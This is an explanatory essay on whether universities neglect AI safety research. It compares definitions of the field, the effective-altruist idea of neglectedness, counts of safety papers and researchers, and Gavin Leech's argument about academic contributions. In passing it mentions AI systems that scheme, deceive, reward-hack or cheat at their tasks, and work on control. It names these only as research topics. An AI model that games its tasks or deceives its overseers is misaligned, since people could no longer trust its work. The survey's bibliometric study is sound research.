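# Is AI safety neglected in universities, and how has the field of AI governance been built?

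## What counts as AI safety research, and what would it mean for universities to neglect it?

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing harm. Researchers in universities, technology companies, charities and government bodies work on it, but they disagree about how much AI research the term covers. Since about 2000, a small but growing number of them have worried that machines more capable than humans could escape human control, and have complained that universities hardly study the danger. Philanthropists who share the worry have paid for research centres, fellowships and new organisations to fill the gap. How large the gap was, and whether it still exists, depends a good deal on what counts as AI safety research.

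In the *narrow sense*, AI safety is research on preventing severe harm from highly capable AI systems, including systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. A typical topic is goal misgeneralisation. For example, if the coin in a game is always at the right-hand end of the level during training, a program meant to learn to fetch the coin may instead learn to run right, and its makers will see no difference until someone moves the coin. In the *broad sense*, AI safety includes all research on making AI systems reliable, secure, fair, explainable or otherwise less harmful. A study of whether a hospital's software refers Black patients for extra care less often than equally sick white patients is safety research only in the broad sense.

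*AI governance* means the norms, laws, policies and institutions that shape how people develop and use AI, and also the study of them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) treats control over computing power as one tool for governing AI. A related proposal would require developers to get a licence before training a model with more than a set amount of computation. Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025) is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety and governance work. It funds both research on what good governance would be and practical work to get companies and governments to adopt it, a distinction it draws in *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*.

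### A disputed boundary

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) compare three definitions of AI safety research in *What Is AI Safety?* The Safety Conception includes all research that aims to prevent or reduce any kind of harm from AI systems. The Catastrophic Conception includes only or mainly research on catastrophes that future systems might cause. The Engineering Conception defines the field by method, and includes work that uses the tools of safety engineering, such as identifying hazards and estimating how likely each one is.

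They defend the Safety Conception, which comes close to the broad sense. The Safety Conception excludes work that aims at something other than reducing harm, such as a paper on who may legitimately hold power over AI or on what justice requires for people whom AI has already harmed.

They argue that defining safety research by catastrophe separates work that belongs together. Most technical safety researchers experiment on existing models, and a method for reading a model's internal workings has no special connection with catastrophe. A language model produces both hate speech and instructions for making bombs because of what was in its training text. They also argue that the definition affects who counts as a safety researcher. Two teams could run almost the same experiment, and under the Catastrophic Conception only the team that tied its results to future systems would be doing safety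 research. That will tend to be the team that already believed in the catastrophe.

One objection to a wider field is that it would give less attention to the worst dangers. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that work on those dangers would lose only its automatic priority, and would keep its place if it really did more to reduce harm. This seems a little too quick, because it assumes a community that ranks projects solely by how much harm each can be expected to prevent. Such a community does better than one with an extra restriction, but in practice funders and reviewers disagree about how much harm a project will prevent. People who draw the narrow boundary do so partly because they think work on speculative dangers will lose out to work on documented ones if the two compete openly.

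People disagree about what counts as AI safety research, and the definition chosen changes the count. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on AI risks it describes as overlooked, puts safety at about 12% of papers at leading AI conferences in 2025. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) puts it at 6.4% for the same year. *Whose Safety?* uses a narrow definition, classifies ordinary reliability research separately and covers a different set of conferences, so the two figures should not be expected to agree.

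### From a fringe institute to the main conferences

AI safety research in the narrow sense began outside universities. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the organisation that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000. In 2003 Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, published a thought experiment about a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips and which turns everything it can reach, including people, into paperclips. *Effective altruism*, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good, got its name in 2011 and became an early and large source of money and staff for AI safety. By 2015 Open Philanthropy had begun making grants in the area. In 2016 the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded a centre at Berkeley, and Dario Amodei and colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which recast the worry as a list of practical problems for machine-learning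 researchers.

Most academics stayed away from AI safety. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, recalled in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that until quite recently they dismissed the subject as "very fringe". Transformer is a publication about AI whose main funder is Coefficient Giving. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) reported that the field still had no independent conference, though its members held regular workshops at the large AI meetings.

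Workshop papers carry less weight in an academic career than papers at the main machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Silva and Oduro found 34 safety papers at those three and seven other conferences in 2020, 160 in 2023, 580 in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025.

### Neglectedness as effective altruists use it

For effective altruists "neglected" is close to a technical term. A problem is neglected when it receives few people or resources relative to what it could usefully absorb, and *neglectedness* is one of three factors in their method for choosing between problems. Holden Karnofsky, a founder of Open Philanthropy, developed the method around 2013, and Owen Cotton-Barratt gave it a quantitative form in 2014. EA Forum's *ITN framework* sets out his definitions:

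- importance = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra person or dollar

Multiplying the three factors cancels the middle terms and leaves the good done per extra person or dollar, which is what someone choosing a career or making a grant wants to know.

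One more researcher adds 1% to a field of 100 people and 0.1% to a field of 1,000. Suppose a 1% increase in effort solves another 0.1% of the problem in either field. The newcomer then solves 0.1% of the problem in the small field, or 0.01% in the large one. If the two problems matter equally, joining the small field does ten times as much good.

Much depends on that "suppose", which treats each proportional increase in effort as equally productive, so that growing from 100 researchers to 200 achieves as much as growing from 1,000 to 2,000. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, argues that returns usually follow this pattern because people take the best opportunities first. *Against neglectedness*, an essay by a critic within the movement, objects that some problems, possibly including AI safety, yield almost nothing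 until the solution is complete. If such a solution needs a fixed amount of work, the later hours count for as much as the early ones. A field may also need years of groundwork before anyone can tell which of its problems are easy, in which case returns rise for a while as it grows.

The same essay argues that the middle terms do nothing because they cancel. That is true algebraically, but people can often estimate the three parts separately when they have no idea how to estimate the whole, so the objection is weak. The point about returns is more serious, because the formula assumes an answer to the empirical question of whether the thousandth safety researcher achieves a tenth of what the hundredth did.

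The 80,000 Hours guide also warns that a carefully chosen narrow problem tends to look more pressing than a broad one, as malaria does beside global health, because it is an especially promising part of the whole. The guide therefore recommends using the same definition to judge a problem's importance and its neglectedness. Someone who counts only researchers in the narrow sense, and so finds a tiny field, cannot consistently credit that field with preventing every kind of harm from AI. Researchers who make ordinary software more robust may also help to prevent severe harm without meaning to. 80,000 Hours usually leaves such indirect effort out of the head-count and lowers its estimate of tractability instead, so a field may need more researchers less than its small head-count suggests.

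### Three claims in one word

Someone who says that universities neglect AI safety may mean that there are few safety papers, that safety makes up a small share of AI research, or that little research addresses the problems that matter most. People conflate these claims, though evidence for one often doesn't support another.

The number of papers on a subject can grow quickly while their share of all papers barely changes. Silva and Oduro's count also covers AI ethics, which they define as research on harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Ethics papers nearly quadrupled, from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025, but their share of all papers stayed between about 5% and 7% because the conferences were growing so fast. Safety papers grew in both number and share. There were 1,282 of them in a single year, which is hard to call few, but they made up about one in sixteen papers at these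 conferences, a share that someone could still think far too small. A much-quoted figure for safety's share of AI papers as a whole is 2%.

The effective altruists' formula does not support that person's view, because it does not include safety's share of AI research. It uses the number of people already working on the problem, so a field of 1,000 is equally crowded whether the rest of AI employs ten thousand people or a million. The share matters only if one adds another premise, for instance that each new AI system can fail in new ways, so safety research must keep pace with *capabilities research*, which aims to make AI systems able to do more. That premise may well be right, but it needs a separate argument, because a count of papers does not show that it is true.

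The claim about the most important problems is separate from the other two. Of the 2,182 safety papers that Silva and Oduro found over six years, a total of 28 were mainly about control (keeping a model safe to use even if it works against its users), scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. These are among the dangers that people cite when they argue that the field is urgent. Nearly three quarters of the papers were about interpretability (the study of models' internal workings), attacks that expose a model's weaknesses, or training models to behave as intended.

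The figure of 28 probably understates the attention that catastrophe receives. Silva and Oduro had language models assign each paper one main topic from its title and abstract, so a paper on attacks that also bears on biological weapons would not be counted under catastrophe. Many safety researchers also post their results online without submitting them to a conference. The count includes papers from companies as well as universities, so it doesn't directly measure what universities produce.

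A deeper difficulty is that people disagree about which problems matter most. Silva and Oduro complain that safety researchers ignore racial harm, because 8 of the 2,182 papers mention race and none names Black communities. They concede that part of this result follows from their definitions, which class most work on bias as ethics, and they rely on further checks, such as where researchers publish work on race and what words they use for the harm. Still, the same set of papers supports charges of neglect both from people who fear engineered pandemics and from people who fear automated racism.

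### Field-building, and who employs safety researchers

People who believed in the gap tried to close it by *field-building*, which means deliberately creating a research or policy field by funding people, institutions, training, meetings and publication venues. In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, Muehlhauser (2017) studied precedents for Open Philanthropy, including bioethics, American geriatrics and the conservative legal movement. He concluded that the obvious methods, such as workshops, fellowships, courses, professorships and centres, have often worked. Such histories cannot establish a programme's *counterfactual effect*, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, because only the first can be observed. Money is also only part of the process. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes how ideas spread among safety researchers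 through web forums and career advice, forecasts, research papers and prize competitions.

Five kinds of institution now employ most of the people who do this work. A university centre draws on its university's budget, government research grants and, in this field, philanthropy. Its staff advance by publishing peer-reviewed papers and winning grants. They have considerable freedom over what to study but earn less than they could at an AI company. The average doctoral stipend in computer science is roughly a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI, according to Transformer.

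Independent non-profits such as Redwood Research and Apollo Research rely mostly on donations, very often from people with ties to effective altruism, because US federal agencies have shown little interest in funding this kind of research. Their staff win their next grant and the respect of colleagues by producing useful results quickly. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he considers far too slow.

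Think tanks write for people in power. Foundations, governments and sometimes companies fund most of their work, and their staff do well when officials read their reports and act on them. Open Philanthropy cites a similar success as an inspiration, although that report came from Harvard. In 1991, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a study of the Soviet nuclear arsenal. Its authors briefed two US senators, who introduced a law under which the United States helped to dismantle more than 7,600 warheads.

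Investors and customers fund company teams, where salaries are high. Managers reward work that improves the company's products or protects its name, and they decide what their researchers may publish. One former OpenAI employee, speaking anonymously to Transformer, said that policy, communications and legal staff combed through drafts, and that colleagues avoided projects they did not expect to get cleared. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, remembered that there was room for research with no commercial use, though he thought it would be harder to find now.

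Government institutes, the newest of the five, are funded by taxes. Officials want tests of new models, technical standards and advice they can use, and they judge staff more by these than by journal articles. Researchers can move easily between all these employers. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, left to found the non-profit Alignment Research Center, and then became head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

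## What share of published AI research is about safety?

All five kinds of employer publish at least some of their research, and papers are easier to count than people. Besides Silva and Oduro, three teams have made large counts of safety papers, with headline figures of about 2%, 8% and 12%. These figures aren't directly comparable because the teams searched different bodies of work, defined safety differently and covered different years.

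Earlier counts were cruder. In *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) searched three publication databases for work on eleven topics, from fairness and privacy to reward hacking (when a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not want). They adjusted their search terms until about 90% of a sample of the results was relevant. They found that research on these topics had grown strongly since 2015, mainly because of work on interpreting and explaining models, and that there was hardly any on AI policy before 2018. They did not compare their total with AI research as a whole. Their broad search also brought in work that few people who worry about losing control of AI would recognise as their field. The journal with the most technical papers was *Expert Systems with Applications*, and decision trees, fuzzy systems and genetic algorithms were among the most common keywords.

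### All AI research

The widest count comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project that tracks scientific publishing. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counts about 45,000 AI safety articles from 2018 to 2023, or about 2% of all AI research. Researchers published roughly four times as many safety articles in 2023 as in 2018, an increase of 312%. An earlier edition, *The state of global AI safety research*, counted about 30,000 articles from 2017 to 2022, with growth of 315% and the same 2% share. The share stayed low because AI research as a whole was also growing quickly.

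ETO's definition is very broad. Prominent clusters of "safety" research in the first edition included gender bias, algorithmic fairness, explainable machine learning and data poisoning (corrupting the data from which a model learns). According to ETO's *How we define AI safety tools*, the staff started with simple labelling rules, such as the presence of certain keywords, and kept a rule only if at least 74% of the articles it picked out were about safety. They used these rules to roughly label a large set of articles, trained a classifier on those labels, and ran it on every English-language AI article in their database.

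ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* extends the data to 2024. The five leading countries for 2019 to 2024 are:

| Country | Safety articles | Growth, 2019–2024 | Share of all safety articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 66% | 21% |
| China | 6,772 | 365% | 12% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 139% | 5% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 119% | 4% |
| India | 2,327 | 1,481% | 4% |

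Carnegie Mellon University published the most, with 646 articles, followed by Tsinghua University (588), the Chinese Academy of Sciences (494), MIT (452), Stanford (445) and Berkeley (412). Eight of the ten most prolific organisations in ETO's list are universities or public research academies. Academics therefore write plenty of papers on AI safety in the broad sense, but this doesn't refute the charge of neglect, because universities publish a great deal on almost every subject.

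The new figures suggest that about 2.8% of AI articles published in the six years to 2024 were about safety. If the 11,829 American safety articles are 21% of the total, the total is about 56,000, and China's figures give almost the same number. ETO also reports nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine and says that these are roughly 10% of all AI research, which implies about two million AI articles. Because these inputs are rounded, the safety share could be anywhere from about 2.5% to 3.3%. The share in 2024 alone would be higher if safety grew faster than the rest of AI.

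The editions are not comparable, so the rise from 2% to 2.8% is not good evidence of progress. The 2018–2023 data include about 13,500 articles with American authors (30% of about 45,000). The 2019–2024 data include only 11,829, even though American output was growing and the newer period replaces an early year with a late one. ETO must have changed what it counts or how it assigns articles to countries, and it does mention improvements to its data on authors' affiliations. For the same reason, the fall in the American share across the three editions, from 40% to 30% to 21%, is weak evidence of a real decline.

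### The main conferences

*How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 post on the web forum LessWrong, covers far fewer papers and uses a narrower definition. It used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to classify all 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS had accepted since 2019, based on their titles and abstracts. Each paper went into one of four classes: safety, in roughly the narrow sense; truthfulness, reliability and explanation; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. The model put 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, in the safety class.

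| Conference year | Safety's share | Number of safety papers | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (no NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The figure for 2026 covers only ICLR and ICML, because NeurIPS had not yet taken place. Silva and Oduro leave out 2026 because several of that year's proceedings had not appeared. Adding NeurIPS might not change the 8.3% much, since the three conferences have had similar shares of safety papers. Even without NeurIPS, 2026 had about a third more safety papers than all of 2025.

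The post's shares are close to those of Silva and Oduro, who found 1.5% for 2023, 4.0% for 2024 and 6.4% for 2025. But both studies could share the same errors, so their agreement is limited evidence that the figures are accurate. About 59% of Silva and Oduro's papers come from the same three conferences. Both teams also used DeepSeek models to classify papers from their titles and abstracts alone, and the names of their four classes are nearly identical.

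The two counts differ more on what the safety papers study. In the LessWrong count, 73% of the papers are on the four largest topics: interpretability (657 papers), alignment training, which means training models to behave as intended (457), robustness against deliberately misleading inputs (298), and red-teaming, or attacking a model to find its weaknesses (286). Control, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, and biological risk account for 101 papers, against 28 in Silva and Oduro's count. Some of the extra papers may date from 2026, which supplies over two fifths of the post's safety papers. Even so, the 101 papers are about 4% of the post's safety papers and 0.2% of everything the conferences accepted, so research on the most feared dangers is a very small share of either count. For the early years, the largest area is robustness in the post and interpretability in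 Silva and Oduro's count, though each includes only a few dozen papers a year from that period.

Only 26 of the 2,328 papers are about policy and governance. This is weak evidence that academics neglect governance, since ICML is an odd place for a lawyer or political scientist to send an article. The number of governance papers counted as safety research also depends on where the line between safety and ethics is drawn. Silva and Oduro, whose count includes three ethics conferences, put 21 papers on policy and governance under safety and 183 on governance and law under ethics.

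The LessWrong analysis also searched the full texts for links to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. A paper counted as linked if one of its authors was affiliated with a listed body or if its acknowledgements credited one. The analysis found links in 5 of 9 safety papers from 2019 and in 150 of the 954 from 2026 whose text could be retrieved. It describes this share as "slightly shrinking", but the share fell from 56% to 16%.

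Nine papers are a poor baseline, but the fall is also steep against a larger one. The search found links in about 600 of roughly 2,300 papers across all years. Excluding 2026, it found them in about 450 of roughly 1,350, or a third, so the 2026 share was about half the earlier average. The search probably missed around 10% of affiliations, which is too few to explain a halving unless the misses were concentrated in 2026.

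The number of papers linked to the listed organisations kept rising, but most of the field's growth came from people with no visible tie to them. Safety may have become an ordinary research topic, or researchers who already worked on attacks or interpretability may have moved to language models, leading the classifier to count their work as safety. The figures are equally consistent with both explanations. The organisations may still have contributed substantially to the growth, because a researcher may take up a topic after reading papers that a philanthropist paid for.

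Among philanthropic funders, authors credited Open Philanthropy most often, in 120 papers, compared with 10 for the Long-Term Future Fund and 8 for the Future of Life Institute. Companies are less prominent than their reputation might suggest. Google DeepMind researchers contributed to 107 safety papers, OpenAI researchers to 74 and Anthropic researchers to 51. Even with no overlap, these papers would make up only a tenth of the total.

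### Five companies and six universities

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares universities with companies, which the conference count does not do. It covers papers on generative AI, meaning mostly language models, from January 2020 to March 2025. The companies are Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the universities are Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington. The researchers kept papers that contained at least one of about two dozen words, such as "risk", "privacy", "bias" or "testing", and then used an OpenAI model to identify which of these were about "safety and reliability". This broad category includes anything that identifies or reduces harm or makes models more reliable.

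By this measure safety accounts for 12% of the universities' papers and 16% of the companies'. The universities still wrote more safety papers, because they published more than twice as much on generative AI overall.

The abstract reports 1,178 safety papers out of 9,439, or 12.5%. A table in the appendix lists 438 safety papers beside 3,140 for the universities, and 255 beside 1,272 for the companies. These add up to much less, partly because the table divides credit by authorship. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets credit for half a paper, and the table leaves out the shares of authors at institutions outside the eleven. This adjustment reduces the 1,178 safety papers to 693.

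The other reason is that the rows labelled "All Generative AI" seem to leave out the safety papers. Before the adjustment, those rows are 6,104 and 2,157, and adding the 1,178 safety papers makes exactly the full 9,439. After the adjustment, the universities' row is 3,140, and adding their 438 safety papers makes 3,578, which the paper elsewhere reports as their total output. Safety's share of the universities' papers is therefore 438 out of 3,578, or 12%. Dividing by 3,140 would wrongly give 14%. For the companies, the share is 255 out of 1,527, or nearly 17%, though the paper reports 16%.

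Company research concentrates on alignment and on testing models before release, while work on ethics and bias is far more prominent at the universities. The companies' papers also attract much more attention, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have more citations for their safety research than any of the six universities. Counting papers therefore overstates the universities' influence. Citations are an imperfect measure of influence too, since a famous laboratory draws readers whatever it publishes.

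Strauss and colleagues are most concerned about what happens once people use these systems. Only 6% of the universities' papers and 4% of the companies' papers dealt with areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion, copyright or factual errors. Sixteen university papers and six company papers dealt with behavioural problems such as flattery and persuasion, and none of them covered addiction or emotional attachment to chatbots. Four papers in the collection examined the moderation and filtering that companies add to a model.

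These percentages are rough because the team found the papers by keyword. For medicine, the keywords were "hospital", "clinician" and "health insurance", so the search would miss an abstract that mentioned only patients. It could also count a paper that contains the word "hospital" but does not study a system that any hospital uses. The low figures for behaviour and moderation are harder to attribute to the choice of keywords. Companies keep most records of how people use their products, which makes the subject difficult for outsiders to study.

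### How 2%, 8% and 12% fit together

| Count | Papers searched | Years | Definition of safety | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | English-language AI articles of every kind | 2018–2023 | very broad | about 2% |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | Papers accepted at ICLR and ICML | 2026 | narrow | 8.3% |
| Strauss and colleagues | Generative AI papers from six universities | 2020–March 2025 | broad | 12% |

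Most of the gap between 2% and 8% comes from comparing an average over several years, including some when very few papers were about safety, with a single recent year. The conference figures for 2019 to 2024 add up to 585 safety papers out of 31,566, or 1.9%, which is about the same share as ETO reports for AI research in general.

The two averages are so close partly by luck. The conference count uses a narrow definition of AI safety, which lowers its share. ETO uses a broad definition, which raises its share, but it also divides by about two million articles, which lowers it. Those articles include applied work that nobody would expect to address AI safety, such as a radiologist's paper on training a program to read scans.

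The share of papers about safety depends on how safety is defined, even within the same set of papers. In Silva and Oduro's collection, safety makes up 3.1% of papers over six years, but safety and ethics together make up 9.2%. Including reliability research would raise the share further. Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) covers many of the same conferences, and its definition of safety includes robustness and the estimation of uncertainty. Silva and Oduro's collection had 1,882 matches for papers that Roytburg and Miller classified as safety. Silva and Oduro's first screening had classified only 27% of these as safety, with 31% under reliability, 32% under general machine learning and the rest under ethics.

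Strauss and colleagues used a broad definition of safety and looked only at research from prominent universities on generative AI, where much of the worry about safety now lies. These choices favour a high share, so their 12% is a poor guide to a typical computer science department.

The conference figures are the best evidence on whether safety, in the narrow sense, is a marginal topic among people who develop machine-learning methods. They support that claim much more strongly for 2022, when safety's share was 1.0%, than for 2026. Only Strauss and colleagues compare universities with companies directly. The universities they studied gave a somewhat smaller share of their generative AI papers to safety than the companies did, which supports a mild version of the claim that universities neglect safety.

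### What a count of papers misses

Paper counts understate how much safety research there is, because a good deal of it never reaches a journal or conference. The undercount is largest for the groups that care least about academic publication. Juric and colleagues noted in 2020 that many of the interesting ideas appeared only in preprints, blog posts and blog comments, and that MIRI had decided to keep most of its work private for security reasons. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* leaves out preprints, workshop papers, reports and forum posts, which its authors regard as a large part of the field. Headcounts of researchers capture some of this work.

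Secrecy can also raise the measured share. Google DeepMind's published output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and Strauss and colleagues suggest it may have been holding papers back for competitive reasons. If a company withholds its best capabilities research but publishes its safety research, safety will look like a bigger part of its work than it is. Nobody outside the companies can tell how much this inflates the 16% figure.

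Paper counts also give important and unimportant papers the same weight. ETO found that the average safety article had 28 citations, against 16 for the average AI article, so safety research does get noticed, but citations don't measure whether it makes AI safer. The LessWrong analysis did not score papers by their relevance to existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, because language models did the task poorly and human judgements sometimes contradicted each other.

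Because safety papers are rare, even a small classifier error rate can distort the total. If a classifier wrongly labeled 1% of about two million AI articles as safety research, it would add about 20,000 false positives, more than a third of ETO's apparent total. The 1% rate is hypothetical, but ETO warns that its model produces some false positives and acknowledges in its *Documentation* that there is "no objectively correct answer" to whether an article is AI safety research.

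Silva and Oduro tested their labels more thoroughly than most. They had a second language model, from a different family, relabel samples of the papers, and it agreed with the first 98% of the time about which to keep as safety or ethics. One of the two authors then read the papers on which the models disagreed, so this check could not catch mistakes that both models made. In 18 of 30 disagreements at the first screening, the original model had kept a paper that the author would have dropped. A second, stricter pass, meant to remove such papers, cut the safety total from 3,172 to 2,182. The models agreed less on that pass, and their agreement was only moderate after allowing for chance.

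## How many people work on AI safety, and should researchers in other academic fields be counted?

A headcount can include researchers whose work never reaches a journal or conference. The most detailed recent one, Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, estimated that there were about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in technical AI safety and about 500 in non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. Two people who each spend half their week on safety count as one FTE. His earlier post, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, put the 2022 totals at 300 and 100. It defined AI safety as work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, which is close to the narrow sense and leaves out research on bias or self-driving cars.

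McAleese found organisations for the 2025 list using Gemini Deep Research, a Google tool that searches the web and writes reports, and data from MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. He then looked at each organisation's team page, LinkedIn entry and publications, and made what he calls an intuitive guess at its FTEs. The largest technical entries are the UK's AI Security Institute (50), Anthropic (40) and METR (31), a non-profit that tests what models can do. The largest non-technical entries are the European AI Office (50) and the Centre for the Governance of AI (40).

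Readers disputed several of the guesses. One put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40 people, while the list gave 30. A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, in Cambridge, thought perhaps a quarter of the 25 people listed for his centre worked on the relevant risks.

### How fast the headcount has grown

McAleese fitted curves to his data and found that the number of technical organisations had grown by 24% a year since 2010 and their FTEs by 21%. The second figure is unreliable because he assumed that each organisation had its 2025 staff numbers in every year since its founding. He therefore counted 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, the year the company was founded. This overstates the early totals and makes growth look slower than it was. A reader who remembered the field in 2015 thought it had at most 30 researchers then, and McAleese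 agreed that his model's figure of about 50 was too high.

The two totals are a better guide. The technical total rose from 300 FTEs to 600 in three years, or about 26% a year, and the non-technical total rose from 100 to 500, or about 71% a year. The technical doubling is fairly believable, since organisations founded in 2023 or later account for about 240 of the 600.

The fivefold rise on the non-technical side is more doubtful. Organisations that already existed in 2022 account for 294 of the 489 non-technical FTEs in McAleese's table, nearly three times his entire non-technical estimate for 2022. Some of them had hired more people, but he also seems to have counted more generously. In 2022 he counted four or five people at the Leverhulme Centre. His new list has 25, a quarter of which would be about six.

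### Where the academics went

The 2022 count put about 80 people in a row called "Other", which covered independent researchers, academics outside the listed groups and participants in programmes such as MATS. The 2025 count has no such row, so it includes academics only if McAleese listed their group or, in a couple of cases, listed them individually. Judging by their names, about sixteen of the active technical entries are university groups or individual academics. Together they have roughly 130 FTEs, a little over a fifth of the technical total. The largest are the Stanford Center for AI Safety (20) and David Krueger's group (15).

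A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Stuart Russell founded at Berkeley, objected that McAleese had counted people working at AI safety organisations, who are fewer than the people working on AI safety. Some academics work almost entirely on AI safety but don't belong to an organisation with "safety" in its name. The researcher also said that his own centre had about 18 technical FTEs, compared with 10 on McAleese's list, and that many Chinese groups were missing. McAleese accepted the main point. Someone who calls herself a language-model researcher and spends half her time on alignment methods would not be in McAleese's total.

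Another reader noticed that McAleese's figures for past years rose with each revision, and inferred that the current total might be 50–100% higher than his estimate, or 900 to 1,200 technical FTEs. This inference is weaker than it seems, because McAleese had also changed his assumption about how organisations grow, which alone would have raised the figures for early years.

Estimates from 2026 are less precise. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems* says the total of 1,100 may be an undercount, for the reason the Berkeley researcher gave, and puts the number of people focused on the most important risks at "a few thousand". The charity compares this with the Nature Conservancy, a single environmental organisation with 3,000 to 4,000 employees. Its career guide, *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)*, estimates that about 1,000 people work on alignment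 and control alone, which is compatible with the larger figure because these are only part of the field. Olson (2026) suggested in a Bloomberg column about AI companies, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight.

Whether the field has 1,100 people or "a few thousand" matters to effective altruists. By their formula for neglectedness, an extra person does a little over a third as much good in a field of 3,000 as in one of 1,100.

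### Leech's argument

Gavin Leech, then a doctoral student, had made a more radical complaint about headcounts in 2020, when effective altruists were quoting figures such as 80,000 Hours' estimate of fewer than 100 people worldwide. In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, Leech (2020) argued that such figures leave out academics whose work helps with safety even though they would not call it safety work.

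He compared these academics with "EA safety", his term for the work of MIRI, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the safety teams at DeepMind and OpenAI, and independent researchers. Perhaps a third of that work took place at universities, and he counted it only as EA safety to avoid counting it twice. "Academia" in his argument means everyone else who researches AI at a university.

A thorough review of AI safety output in 2019 covered about 110 researchers, most of them effective altruists or close to the movement. By comparison, Leech estimates that 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI.

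He then argues that some research on making systems more capable also makes present systems safer. If noise can reliably break a system, fixing that improves both its capability and its safety. Methods for seeing what a system has learned are another example, and 6 of 11 then-current proposals for aligning highly advanced AI relied on them.

Leech's next, more controversial premise is that at least some work on the safety of current systems will transfer to the alignment of much more advanced ones. An even weaker version requires only that such work help somehow, for instance by persuading sceptics that the problem is real. DeepMind researcher Victoria Krakovna's list of cases in which AI systems found ways to cheat at their tasks had helped him persuade specialists of this.

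If these premises hold, a small fraction of an enormous field is doing relevant work, and safety is less neglected than the headcounts imply. Leech also predicted that academia would do more safety work over time and could eventually dwarf the dedicated community.

### The calculation

To estimate the relevant fraction, Leech used four quantities:

- C = share of academic AI work that is on capabilities
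- S = share that is on short-term safety
- CS = share of capabilities work that overlaps with short-term safety
- SL = share of short-term safety work that overlaps with long-term safety

The relevant share of academic AI work is then (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL). Multiplying this share by the number of academics gives the number of relevant academics. Leech then applied an 80% discount, assuming that a unit of this adjacent work achieves a fifth as much as a unit of work aimed directly at the problem.

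Suppose C is 80%, S is 4%, and both overlaps are 10%. These values are only illustrative. Leech put his own guesses into an online model and warned that its average outputs were "not to be trusted". The capabilities route gives 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.8%, and the safety route gives 0.04 × 0.1 = 0.4%. The total is 1.2% of 84,000 academics, or 1,008 people. After the 80% discount, they count as about 202 dedicated researchers, nearly twice the 110 in the review.

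The conclusion reverses when the discount passes 89%, because 11% of 1,008 is about 110. The reversal point depends on how much academic work is relevant in the first place:

| Relevant share of academic AI work | Relevant academics, out of 84,000 | Discount above which 110 dedicated researchers contribute more |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 420 | 74% |
| 1.2% | 1,008 | 89% |
| 3% | 2,520 | 96% |
| 10% | 8,400 | 99% |

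Under Leech's own discount, academia contributes as much to AI safety as the dedicated community if about 0.65% of its AI work is relevant, or about one researcher in 150. This threshold is low, which explains why he could be confident that academia contributes notably while having little confidence in any particular number.

But SL, the overlap between short-term and long-term safety, multiplies both terms, so the whole estimate depends on it. Halving it to 5% in the example leaves 101 equivalents, slightly fewer than in the dedicated community. If it is zero, academia contributes nothing, however many people it employs. Leech acknowledges that if short-term and long-term safety are separate problems, a discount is the wrong method and the relevance of academic work is close to zero.

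He thought the estimate was conservative because it left out industry, other academic disciplines, and advantages such as experienced supervisors, policy influence and access to government funding. But the argument supports a weaker conclusion than its title suggests, because nobody had measured SL.

### How steep should the discount be?

Most replies to Leech's post accepted that some academic work helps but disputed how much. A commenter named Buck gave the post's view about a 30% chance of being roughly right. He thought alignment needs people who are trying to solve it, and that research done for other purposes would rarely help with its core problems. He estimated that the dedicated community did about 70% of the work, weighted by value. In the example above, academia's share would then equal the work of 47 dedicated researchers, which would imply a discount of about 95%.

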